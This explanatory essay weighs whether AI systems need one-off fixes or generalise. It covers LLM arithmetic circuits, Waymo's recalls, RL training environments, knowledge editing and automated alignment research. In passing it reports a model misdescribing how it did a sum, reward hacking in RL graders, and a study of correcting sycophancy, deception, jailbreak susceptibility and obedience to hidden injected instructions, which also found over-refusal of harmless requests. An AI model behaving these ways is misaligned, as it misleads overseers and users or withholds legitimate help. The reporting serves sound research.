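Within months, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reported a more orderly method in three mid-sized language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent numbers along a spiral, which records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. They proposed that the models add by combining two spirals into the one for the answer, which is close to the method in Nanda's tiny network. The spiral for the sum fit the models' internal activity remarkably well given how few adjustable numbers it used, and they took this as compelling evidence that all three models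 use the method. They were less sure which parts of a model carry out each step.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found something in between when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum as near 92, another computed the last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which was not what the researchers had seen inside it.

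The component for "6 plus 9" is more informative because it was also active in texts that contained no written sum. In one, the model was predicting the end time of an astronomical measurement. In another, it was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding the volume number to a date around the journal's founding gives the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. No one had written a patch for journal citations, so this is good evidence that a model can reuse a heuristic far from the problems it most obviously fits. However, a handful of traced examples can't show how often that happens.

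Researchers still disagree about whether LLMs learn heuristics or structured algorithms. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that studies have found evidence of each, and describes a unified account as an open problem. The distinction matters less to the long-tail argument than it may seem, because a set of heuristics that covers almost every new case is more useful than an algorithm that covers half of them. However, a model that relies on heuristics is harder to trust where nobody has tested it.

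### Rare concepts need examples of their own

Arithmetic has rules to find. Much of what a model needs to know does not, and there the evidence favours Marcus more. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 34 models that connect images with text. Some match pictures to descriptions and others generate pictures. The researchers took 4,029 concepts from standard tests and counted how often each appeared in the training data, in both the picture and its caption. Performance on a concept rose in a straight line as its frequency rose exponentially:

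$$\text{performance} \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10}(\text{frequency})$$

Each tenfold increase brings the same improvement, as in the earlier toy formula for compute. The pattern held when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images, and it also appeared in models trained on artificial images with a different mix of concepts. Near-copies of the test images therefore probably don't explain the result.

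More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets. Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 models they tried scored lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard image test, by up to 20 percentage points.

Marcus welcomed this as a result that casts serious doubt on scaling. It supports the part of his argument about diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence that rare situations need separate fixes. Nobody can name a wormsnake without having come across the name, so a model's failure to do so shows a gap in its knowledge rather than an inability to apply what it knows to a new scene. And if the same curve holds as a dataset grows, ten times as much data with the same mix of concepts would raise performance on rare and common concepts by about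 the same number of points. This takes much more data, but it improves performance on thousands of concepts at once without anyone having to list them.

The larger models in the study were also catching up on the rare concepts, with scores on the rare-concept test rising about 1.6 points for each additional point on ImageNet. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 20-point gap can't be used to predict how current systems would perform.

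## What have driverless cars shown?

Driving is the longest-running public test of whether a learned system can cope with rare situations. A Carnegie Mellon University truck was driving itself on roads in 1986, and Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, has offered the public driverless rides since 2020.

Roads are Brooks's main example of an open world, where, unlike in chess, nobody can list everything that might turn up. A driver also has to work out what other people are trying to do.

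Brooks describes an example from outside his own house in his yearly review of his forecasts (Brooks, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). A delivery truck had parked facing up a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, and its driver was unloading a nine-foot load that stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried three times to squeeze past. Each time, Brooks walked towards it until it stopped or backed away. He thinks any human driver would have realised that the truck was going to leave uphill, and would have turned around. The Waymo eventually turned around too, but Brooks suspects that a remote worker told it to.

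### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work for five years, had a perfect ride in an early Waymo in about 2014 and thought the product was nearly ready. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described the long wait that followed as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has only its first nine, and each further nine (99 per cent, then 99.9 per cent) takes about as much work as the one before.

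If each nine takes an amount of work *w*, the share of failures left after total work *W* is

$$f = 10^{-W/w}$$

This is more hopeful than it sounds, because in the earlier long-tail example each tenfold cut in failures took ten times as many fixes. For the work per nine to stay constant, later fixes must each cover many more situations, or engineers must get much faster at making them. Returns still diminish, because each nine prevents fewer failures than the last for the same work. Going from 90 to 99 per cent prevents nine failures in every hundred trips, while going from 99 to 99.9 per cent prevents fewer than one.

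Karpathy based his rule on experience, not measurement. He was unsure whether Tesla gained two nines or three while he was there, and he didn't define what counts as a failure, so the work needed for each nine may actually have been rising slowly.

Each additional nine of reliability does get harder to prove. If a car fails on a share *p* of its trips, the chance that it completes *N* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*N*. A company therefore needs about 3,000 faultless trips to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a thousand fails, and about 3 million for one in a million.

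Waymo can now complete three million trips in about six weeks, which would have taken more than a year at its May 2024 rate. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week that month to more than 500,000 in early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. A larger fleet also encounters rare situations more often, so the public may see more strange failures even as the cars improve.

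### Safer on average, with people on call

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a study of 56.7 million miles that its cars drove with nobody behind the wheel, up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from its mandatory reports to the federal government and compared the crash rates with those of human drivers in similar vehicles, on similar types of road and in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag-deployment crashes and serious-injury crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent rarer (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent).

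Waymo has since claimed even better results. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) gives the company's figures as 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo has an interest in these comparisons, but the trend has some outside support. In its own analysis of federal data, the Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles still tripled in 2025, because there were more cars on the road.

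The record of driverless cars reflects the work of human helpers as well as the cars' own driving. When a Waymo can't resolve a situation, it can send a request to a remote worker, who gives it high-level instructions but doesn't steer it. The companies don't publicize how often this happens. Brooks repeats a common belief that it happens once every few miles.

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked intersections while waiting for human help. Waymo had programmed them to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests piled up. The cars already had the right rule but lacked enough confidence to always apply it without help. Waymo responded with an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they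 can proceed more decisively.

### What happened after each fix

Waymo's safety recalls are an unusually good record of special-case fixes, because American companies must tell the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, what went wrong and what they will change. These recalls are usually software updates, which can reach the whole fleet at once.

Some of the fixes seem to have worked. In May 2024, an empty Waymo in Phoenix hit a utility pole at low speed. Waymo changed its software to treat hitting a pole as more damaging, and added the hard edges of roads to its maps. Its cars had also been running into gates and chains. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that these collisions were part of a federal investigation that began the same month with 22 reports of odd or possibly illegal driving, and ended after Waymo updated its software. CBS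 News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists Waymo's recent troubles and includes neither fault, although minor collisions with gates may not make the news.

Other faults were harder to fix. In September 2025, a Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus with its lights flashing and its stop signs out. Tekedra Mawakana, the company's co-chief executive, called this an "edge case". After several more incidents, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. The school district in Austin reported further violations even after Waymo said it had updated the software. The situation was foreseeable, since every learner driver in America has to know the rule about school buses. The cars failed to apply that rule consistently across the many ways a bus can stop.

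The flood recall of May 2026 shows that recognising a hazard isn't enough to avoid it either. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo in San Antonio detected water across a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps the same day. It still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets, which suggests the first restrictions were too narrow.

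The clearest case of a recurring fault is freeway construction. When Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, one of its software directors said that roadworks and police activity could look different there than on city streets. By June 2026, its cars had driven into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May, and it recalled 3,871 of them while it worked on the software. The cars returned to freeways in July.

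Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo recorded another 11 incidents in closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) draws on the company's recall documents for these numbers. None of the incidents involved a collision or an injury. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. Five days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. At the end of November, it still had no permanent fix.

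These counts show that engineers can know about a kind of situation, collect a dozen failures and work on it for months without making the cars reliable there. Construction zones are one kind of situation, but each has a different arrangement of cones, signs and lorries, and a fix has to work across all of them. The variety within each kind of situation therefore adds to the difficulty, as does the number of kinds. The counts can't show whether the summer's changes helped, because Waymo's fleet and service area had grown in the meantime. To judge that, we would need Waymo to say how many closed lanes its cars met before and after the update.

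The second November recall went better. Some cars had not stayed stopped when police officers directed traffic by hand, but Waymo had deployed a fix before it filed the recall.

Waymo's immediate response to both floods and freeways was to keep its cars away from them. Brooks recommends this kind of restriction when he argues that companies should control where people use AI systems. It protects the public, but it limits where the cars can drive without making them better at handling those conditions.

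### Replacing hand-written code

Tesla has tried to do without most hand-written rules. In an end-to-end system, a neural network turns camera images directly into driving commands, without separate hand-written steps for tasks such as deciding who goes first at a junction. According to Tesla's release notes from early 2024, version 12 of its driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips.

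This is good evidence that learning can take over work that engineers once did by writing rules. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because Tesla's customers still had to supervise the software. Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Brooks notes that the company had reported at least seven accidents by October. Without mileage, that count can't be compared with Waymo's crash rates. In 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, a purpose-built taxi, in Austin, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day.

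Karpathy expects Tesla's approach to spread more easily than Waymo's, which relies on more sensors. He used to run Tesla's programme, so he may be biased. Brooks thinks only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter in the United States. We can't tell from Tesla's and Waymo's results whether end-to-end learning is better, because their cars also differ in sensors, maps and the amount of human supervision.

Waymo has moved towards a more general model. In December 2025, it described a large "foundation model" that it uses to train the smaller models in its cars. One part, built on Google's general-purpose AI model Gemini, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Waymo also checks the car's planned path separately. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the general model has improved the driving. The flood and construction failures of 2026 came after Waymo described the model, so it had not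 yet given the cars enough common sense to make targeted fixes unnecessary.

### How the forecasts fared

Enthusiasts were badly wrong about when driverless cars would arrive. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 predictions that industry executives made around 2017. The dates for 18 of them had passed by the end of 2025, and by his reckoning none of those 18 had come true. His scoring is strict, since he doesn't count a car as self-driving if it can call a person for help.

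The same rule makes his own biggest miss look smaller. In 2018, he predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, he conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like this, eight years early. But he discounted it because the cars had remote helpers and would stop in fewer places than human drivers do. The remote help is a fair objection to calling the cars fully autonomous. But passengers were taking rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and most people who read the forecast in 2018 would probably have taken it to rule that out.

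Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028, and that forecast may well hold. Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026. Some of these contain several large cities, but Waymo would still need to expand very quickly in 2027 to reach 50. But Brooks underestimated Tesla. In January 2026, he thought a taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment. The Cybercab was in Austin before the end of the year, though the scale of its deployment there is a separate question.

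### What another city takes

Waymo has expanded faster over time, whereas each launch would take about as long as the one before if every city had its own long list of special cases. It was serving five cities in November 2025, five years after it opened to the public in Phoenix (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*, 2025). It added about ten more areas in the following year. In September 2026, it began opening Denver, San Diego and Tampa to the public at the same time (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October, it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage across five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

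Most of what the cars learn in one city therefore seems to transfer to the next. Waymo clearly prepares new cities faster than it used to, but it's not as clear that each one costs less. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion to expand, which allowed it to prepare several cities at once, and it doesn't publish what each one costs. Some launches were also small. Denver started with only dozens of cars, according to a Bloomberg estimate cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Running costs matter too. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

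Driverless cars have become reliable enough for ordinary service on the streets of some cities. They got there through both broad learning and targeted fixes, years later than their makers promised. Driving on a new kind of road exposed far more problems than driving in a new city. Waymo's cars failed in the same way on freeways in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the company was able to expand on city streets in ten new areas.

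Patel suggested to Karpathy that other uses of AI might avoid most of the wait. He argued that much of the decade went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar scenes, which today's large models already have. Using one in a new occupation might then be like taking a driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy agreed that software spreads far more easily than cars, but he thought that language models still had many gaps to fill and that nobody knew how much they could really do without extra work.

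## Must language models be taught one skill, or one correction, at a time?

AI companies fill many of these gaps by having models practise. They build training environments for skills such as fixing bugs, shopping online and making spreadsheets. These environments are simulated tasks with automatic graders, used in reinforcement learning. If practising one skill improves others, a limited number of environments could prepare a model for many jobs. Otherwise, someone has to build new environments for every skill.

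### How a model practises

Barber and Denain describe the process in a January 2026 survey for the research institute Epoch AI, for which they interviewed 18 people who build or use environments. One of their examples is a copy of Excel. Training with it goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as making a table of revenue by region from raw sales data.
2. It works on the task with the tools that the environment provides, which here means clicking on cells and typing into them.
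3. A grader compares the finished spreadsheet with a correct one and gives it a score. In a programming environment, the grader would run tests on the code.
4. The model attempts the same task many times, starting from an identical copy each time.
5. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely.

In GRPO, a common method for the last step, the adjustment for attempt *i* depends on how its score *r* compares with the others:

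$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r̄* is the average score and *s* is the standard deviation. Suppose 2 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. Each success gets a weight of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.2, so the rare successes have a large effect. If all 64 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of the people interviewed therefore wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Once it solves a task about 70 per cent of the time, a company might replace it with a harder one.

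The graders also need fixes. Models sometimes earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model told to repair a program might look up a later version that programmers had already repaired. The interviewees said resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

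### Who builds the environments and what they cost

Some AI companies build their own environments and also buy them from start-ups and from firms that used to supply human-labelled data. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Dylan Patel (2026) count more than 35 start-ups in the market. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research to the industry, and they present many of their figures as beliefs, not measurements. They say OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites and Anthropic works with more than a dozen suppliers.

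Barber and Denain collected these typical prices. The website figure comes from SemiAnalysis and the compute figure from Mechanize, a company that sells environments.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | up to about $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Compute to train on one task | about $2,400 |

In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That is a lot for a new market, but far less than the about $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026.

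Mathematics and programming tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. Demand has since grown for office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

Programming also has a public archive of solved problems, which most office work lacks. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process that started with about 450,000 proposed changes to open-source programs. A language model worked out how to install each program. The process kept a change only if it made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing that had worked. This left 21,336 tasks that already had tests to grade them. Another process creates tasks by adding bugs to working code. No comparable archive exists for work such as negotiating with suppliers, so people have to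 write more of those tasks by hand.

### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) thinks this market reveals a weakness in the models. He points out that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use before they start work. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job, as people do, there is no point in building in skills such as spreadsheet work now, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not near. By AGI he means something like the ability to automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs completely.

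Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the market to the era of expert systems. Companies once paid specialists to help turn their knowledge into rules, and now pay specialists to write tasks and example answers. The labour is similar, but one of XCON's rules applied only when its conditions matched, whereas a training task changes parameters that the model uses for everything else.

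The first half of the dilemma is too strong. Even if models will learn on the job in two years, a $20,000 environment is worth buying if it earns back its price before then. A company that doesn't know when models will learn on the job also has good reason to buy environments in the meantime. The spending suggests that AI companies don't expect human-like learning within months, but it is little evidence of whether they expect it within five years.

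One reply to Dwarkesh Patel is that a company pays to train a skill only once, and every copy of the model then has it. Kourabi and Patel note that buyers of copied websites also reuse them to train later models. Dwarkesh Patel accepts this argument for common tools such as web browsers, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job depends on one company's ways of doing things. He describes a biologist who spends time judging whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her they could easily train a model for that. Dwarkesh Patel replies that it would not be worth building one training process for the way her lab prepares slides, and then another for the lab's next small task.

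Rough arithmetic shows that both sides are right, but about different parts of a job. A forum comment titled *I think I agree with this?* raises the question of what it would cost to give every major job the treatment that mathematics and coding are getting. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations and each needs 10,000 tasks. At $1,000 a task, the 10 million tasks would cost $10 billion, and training on them would take another $24 billion in compute at Mechanize's estimate. The number of tasks is a guess, but the $34 billion total is less than two years of OpenAI's projected spending on research compute. The largest companies could therefore afford to teach the shared part of most office jobs even if almost nothing transferred. The biologist's task would be harder to afford, because a thousand examples at the same price would cost one laboratory $1 million.

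Another reply is that companies only need to train an AI researcher, which will then invent a better way to learn. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make slides, so companies that teach this must expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. This second point is weak, because a company can aim to automate research and also want to sell a product to consultants this year.

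The most important reply is that practice in enough different environments might produce a general learner. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, compare reinforcement learning now with language modeling before GPT-3, when developers had to fine-tune a model for each task. GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, because it had trained on so much varied text. They expect reinforcement learning to produce similarly general abilities once companies train models in thousands of varied environments.

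They estimate that this would require tasks that would take people about 10,000 years to complete. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, trained on about six years' worth. To supply the rest, they propose giving models a detailed specification of an existing program and having them rebuild it. A grader would check whether the copy behaves exactly like the original.

Barnett and colleagues founded Mechanize, so they profit if AI companies agree with them. Even so, they concede that the abilities models learn in today's narrow environments generalise poorly, and they doubt that training models to rebuild software will be enough to automate all work. Their comparison with GPT-3 shows that variety can produce general ability in pretraining, but it doesn't show that variety will do the same in reinforcement learning.

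Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) is more cautious about the gains from better RL environments. It calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and it expects improvements in their quality to matter a great deal. But such improvements probably already drove much of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so progress could continue at its usual pace, without a sudden leap, as long as people keep building better environments.

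### What Patel thought eight months later

By August 2026, Patel had softened the first half of his dilemma. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he sets out the companies' argument more fully. They say that models need vastly more training examples than people do, but that the cost of training is spread over billions of sessions, and that users are affected by how quickly a model learns within a session. Patel agrees that this kind of learning has been improving. He now says that training in environments makes a model competent enough to be sent out to gain real experience, so building skills in would not be pointless.

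He still doubts that it will be enough. He argues that current methods require tasks that a model can practise thousands of times from the same starting point, with results that can be checked. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming. It is easy to check whether an order on Amazon went through, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that all tried the same checkout. Companies can get around this by copying the website, but they can't make a replayable copy of an election campaign or a court case, where one attempt may take months.

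Patel calls it "an open empirical question" whether practice on office tasks would prepare a model for such work. He would prefer models to learn from their daily work. Some already do in a limited way. The coding tool Cursor learns from more than 400 million requests a day which suggested edits its users accept, but it learns the same thing for everyone. One laboratory's slides would provide far too little data for that method.

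Patel suggests letting a model work on a project for a week, then training the original model to make the same predictions as the one with the whole week's work in its context. He sketches how this could work by the end of 2027. In December 2025, he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years. The two views are compatible if the first versions are crude, as he expected then.

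### Does practice in mathematics help with anything else?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether training a model only on mathematics improves its other skills. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion parameters and no post-training, on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy was fine-tuned to imitate correct worked solutions written by a larger model. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and earned a reward for each correct answer.

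The researchers then gave them four tests in each of three areas. The second area included programming, science and planning, and the third included conversation, common sense and following instructions. These are the average scores:

| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
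| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning model on other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0.)

The two copies improved by similar amounts in mathematics, but reinforcement learning raised the third group of scores while fine-tuning more than halved them. On a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned copy's score fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the other's rose to 70.0. Narrow training can therefore damage abilities it was not meant to change.

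The gain in other reasoning is probably smaller than it looks. About two thirds of it came from one planning test, on which reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4 and fine-tuning raised it slightly higher. On the other three tests, reinforcement learning raised the average by about 10 points and fine-tuning by about one. Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to answer questions at all, since the original model had no post-training.

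Huan and colleagues found the same pattern across more than 20 publicly available models. Those trained by reinforcement learning transferred their skill in mathematics to other tasks better, whatever their size. The researchers attribute this to reinforcement learning changing a model less. In the reinforcement-learning copy, the words whose probabilities shifted most were logical ones such as "but" and "so". In the fine-tuned copy, the probabilities of many words unrelated to the task shifted too.

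This experiment is good evidence against the idea that every skill needs its own training, since a model that had practised only mathematics also got better at programming. It also supports a weaker version of that idea, because transfer shrank as the tasks became less like mathematics, and Patel's examples of politics and business are much further from mathematics than anything on these tests. But the experiment can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of a model practising on its own answers, because the fine-tuned copy imitated another model's writing. Its test questions are also much shorter and tidier than the work in real jobs.

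### Does correcting one fact correct the facts that follow from it?

The same question applies to corrections. Researchers first studied it carefully by correcting single facts, because it is easy to say what else should change when a fact does. A model taught that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also infer that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, collected thousands of changes to facts, some real and some invented. They applied them to language models using methods that replace one fact by altering a small part of the parameters. They then asked the models about related facts, including some that should have stayed the same. To keep the test fair, they counted only edits that had worked and only questions about facts the model had known beforehand.

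On average, the edited models answered between 38 and 66 per cent of these questions correctly. They nearly always applied the change when a question used another name for the same person, but they often failed to draw logical conclusions from it. With one editing method, the model GPT-J correctly answered 54 per cent of the questions requiring such conclusions when the edits concerned randomly chosen subjects, but only 5.5 per cent when they concerned famous subjects, about which a model stores many related facts.

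Edits also caused new mistakes. Cohen and colleagues examined samples of wrong answers, and in at least 68 per cent of these answers the model gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or said that the answer was unknown, instead of repeating its old answer.

Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than editing the parameters. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it raised the average by 29 points. The model could apparently reason much better from a fact in its prompt than from one edited into its parameters. The difficulty of spreading new information through the parameters also applies to Patel's hope of turning a week's experience into lasting knowledge.

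These models date from 2023 or earlier, and the larger ones did better after their parameters were edited, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The editing methods were also designed to change as little as possible, unlike ordinary post-training. Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026 (*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*).

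### Does correcting one kind of bad behaviour correct its relatives?

Corrections to behaviour look more promising. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of failure. These included sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception, unsupported claims, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, Chen through its fellowship programme, and Wen is at the University of California, Berkeley.

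Each agent worked on one kind of failure in a small open model. It proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It was not allowed to train on the test questions or to copy answers from a stronger model. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

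The agents had to improve results on three to five tests of the same failure at once. The jailbreak tests, for example, disguised harmful requests by adding a string of odd text, using role-play or rewording them. The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which falls to zero if even one test shows no improvement.

For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on another test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing mostly worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is strong evidence that one correction can cover many situations that nobody trained on.

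The size of the improvement varied a lot. In the simulated conversations, where lower scores are better, the score for obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page fell from 8.7 to 2.1, while the score for deception fell only from 7.5 to 5.7. The best method against sycophancy achieved 26 per cent of the possible improvement on the agents' own tests.

Variety in the tests mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve a single test of resistance to hidden instructions, the best method closed 71 per cent of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2 per cent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 per cent on the other. Three larger groups of agents each worked on a different jailbreak test, and on average their methods made almost no difference on the tests they hadn't worked on. Fixes made in response to a single kind of example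 can therefore be as narrow as the long-tail argument assumes, even when a broader fix is available. The result also gives Barnett and colleagues some support, though it concerns variety within one kind of failure, not across occupations.

Corrections can spread too far as well. One agent was trying to stop a small model from repeating false statements added to its prompt. The simplest fix was to train the model to ignore the added text, but it might then also ignore legitimate instructions, such as a request for a particular format. So the agent wrote pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. To get both right, the model had to respond to whether the statement was true.

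To see whether corrections interfere with each other, the researchers ran agents for a week on two larger models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. On the 72-billion-parameter model, 141 of 227 attempts improved all ten, and none made any of them significantly worse. On the 32-billion-parameter model, 116 of 340 improved all ten, and two made at least one significantly worse. Because the score rewarded broad improvement, these results show that the corrections are compatible, but not that correcting one failure by itself would leave the others unaffected.

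But the models also began to refuse harmless requests. For this reason, the researchers rejected the highest-scoring attempt on the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 48. The best acceptable attempt scored less than 22. A company that measured only harmful behaviour would have chosen the model that scored 48 and then needed another round of corrections to make it useful again.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised that version's score to 65 per cent, while the released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. That is very little data for ten kinds of failure. However, the early version had already received some training in good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 selected the examples using the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the final score.

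Most of these failures concern how a model uses abilities it already has. For example, the small model in the deception experiment could name the capital of Australia but gave a false answer under pressure. Getting a model to use what it has learned may be easier than teaching it a skill it lacks, so these results may not apply to the gaps that companies fill with environments.

The method also works only on failures that people have already noticed and can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated researchers could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other agents detect when the work is hard to check. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare or new failures may have no test, which leaves the agents nothing to improve. They suggest having software build a realistic test from a few examples of a newly discovered failure.

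## Do the rules around a model grow or shrink as models improve?

Outsiders rarely see the corrections that companies make through training, but they can see more of the software around a model. They got an unusually complete view of it in March 2026, when Anthropic released a version of Claude Code with a file that let anyone turn the scrambled program back into readable source code. *Inside Claude Code* recounts that an intern at a blockchain start-up noticed and posted more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already made over 40,000 copies. A company spokesperson attributed the leak to human error (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

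Marcus thinks a leading coding agent is full of hand-written rules, as we would expect if AI systems need many of them to work reliably.

### Marcus's reading of the leaked code

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code owes its success to neurosymbolic AI rather than to scale. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules, an approach he has recommended for 25 years. His evidence is a file called print.ts, which he describes as the core of Claude Code, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, nested up to 12 levels deep. He says the file does pattern matching, which language models are supposed to be good at, and that Anthropic wrote it by hand because a language model is too erratic to trust when the patterns have to be right.

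print.ts is probably not the core of the program. bits-bytes-nn (2026), in *Claude Code Exposed*, places the agent's main loop in another file, query.ts. That loop takes in the user's request, runs the tools the model asks for and feeds the results back to the model. *Impact Assessment*, an anonymous analysis of the leak, also puts the loop there. The name print.ts matches Claude Code's "print mode", in which another program runs the agent without the usual screen and collects its output. If that is what the file is for, many of its branches will deal with things like output formats, interruptions and lost connections.

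The number 486 also means less than it seems to. Vaughan (2026), in *Claude Code Source Leak*, gives it as a measure of cyclomatic complexity, which programmers use to judge how tangled a piece of code is. For a single function, it is

$$\text{complexity} = \text{number of yes-or-no decisions} + 1$$

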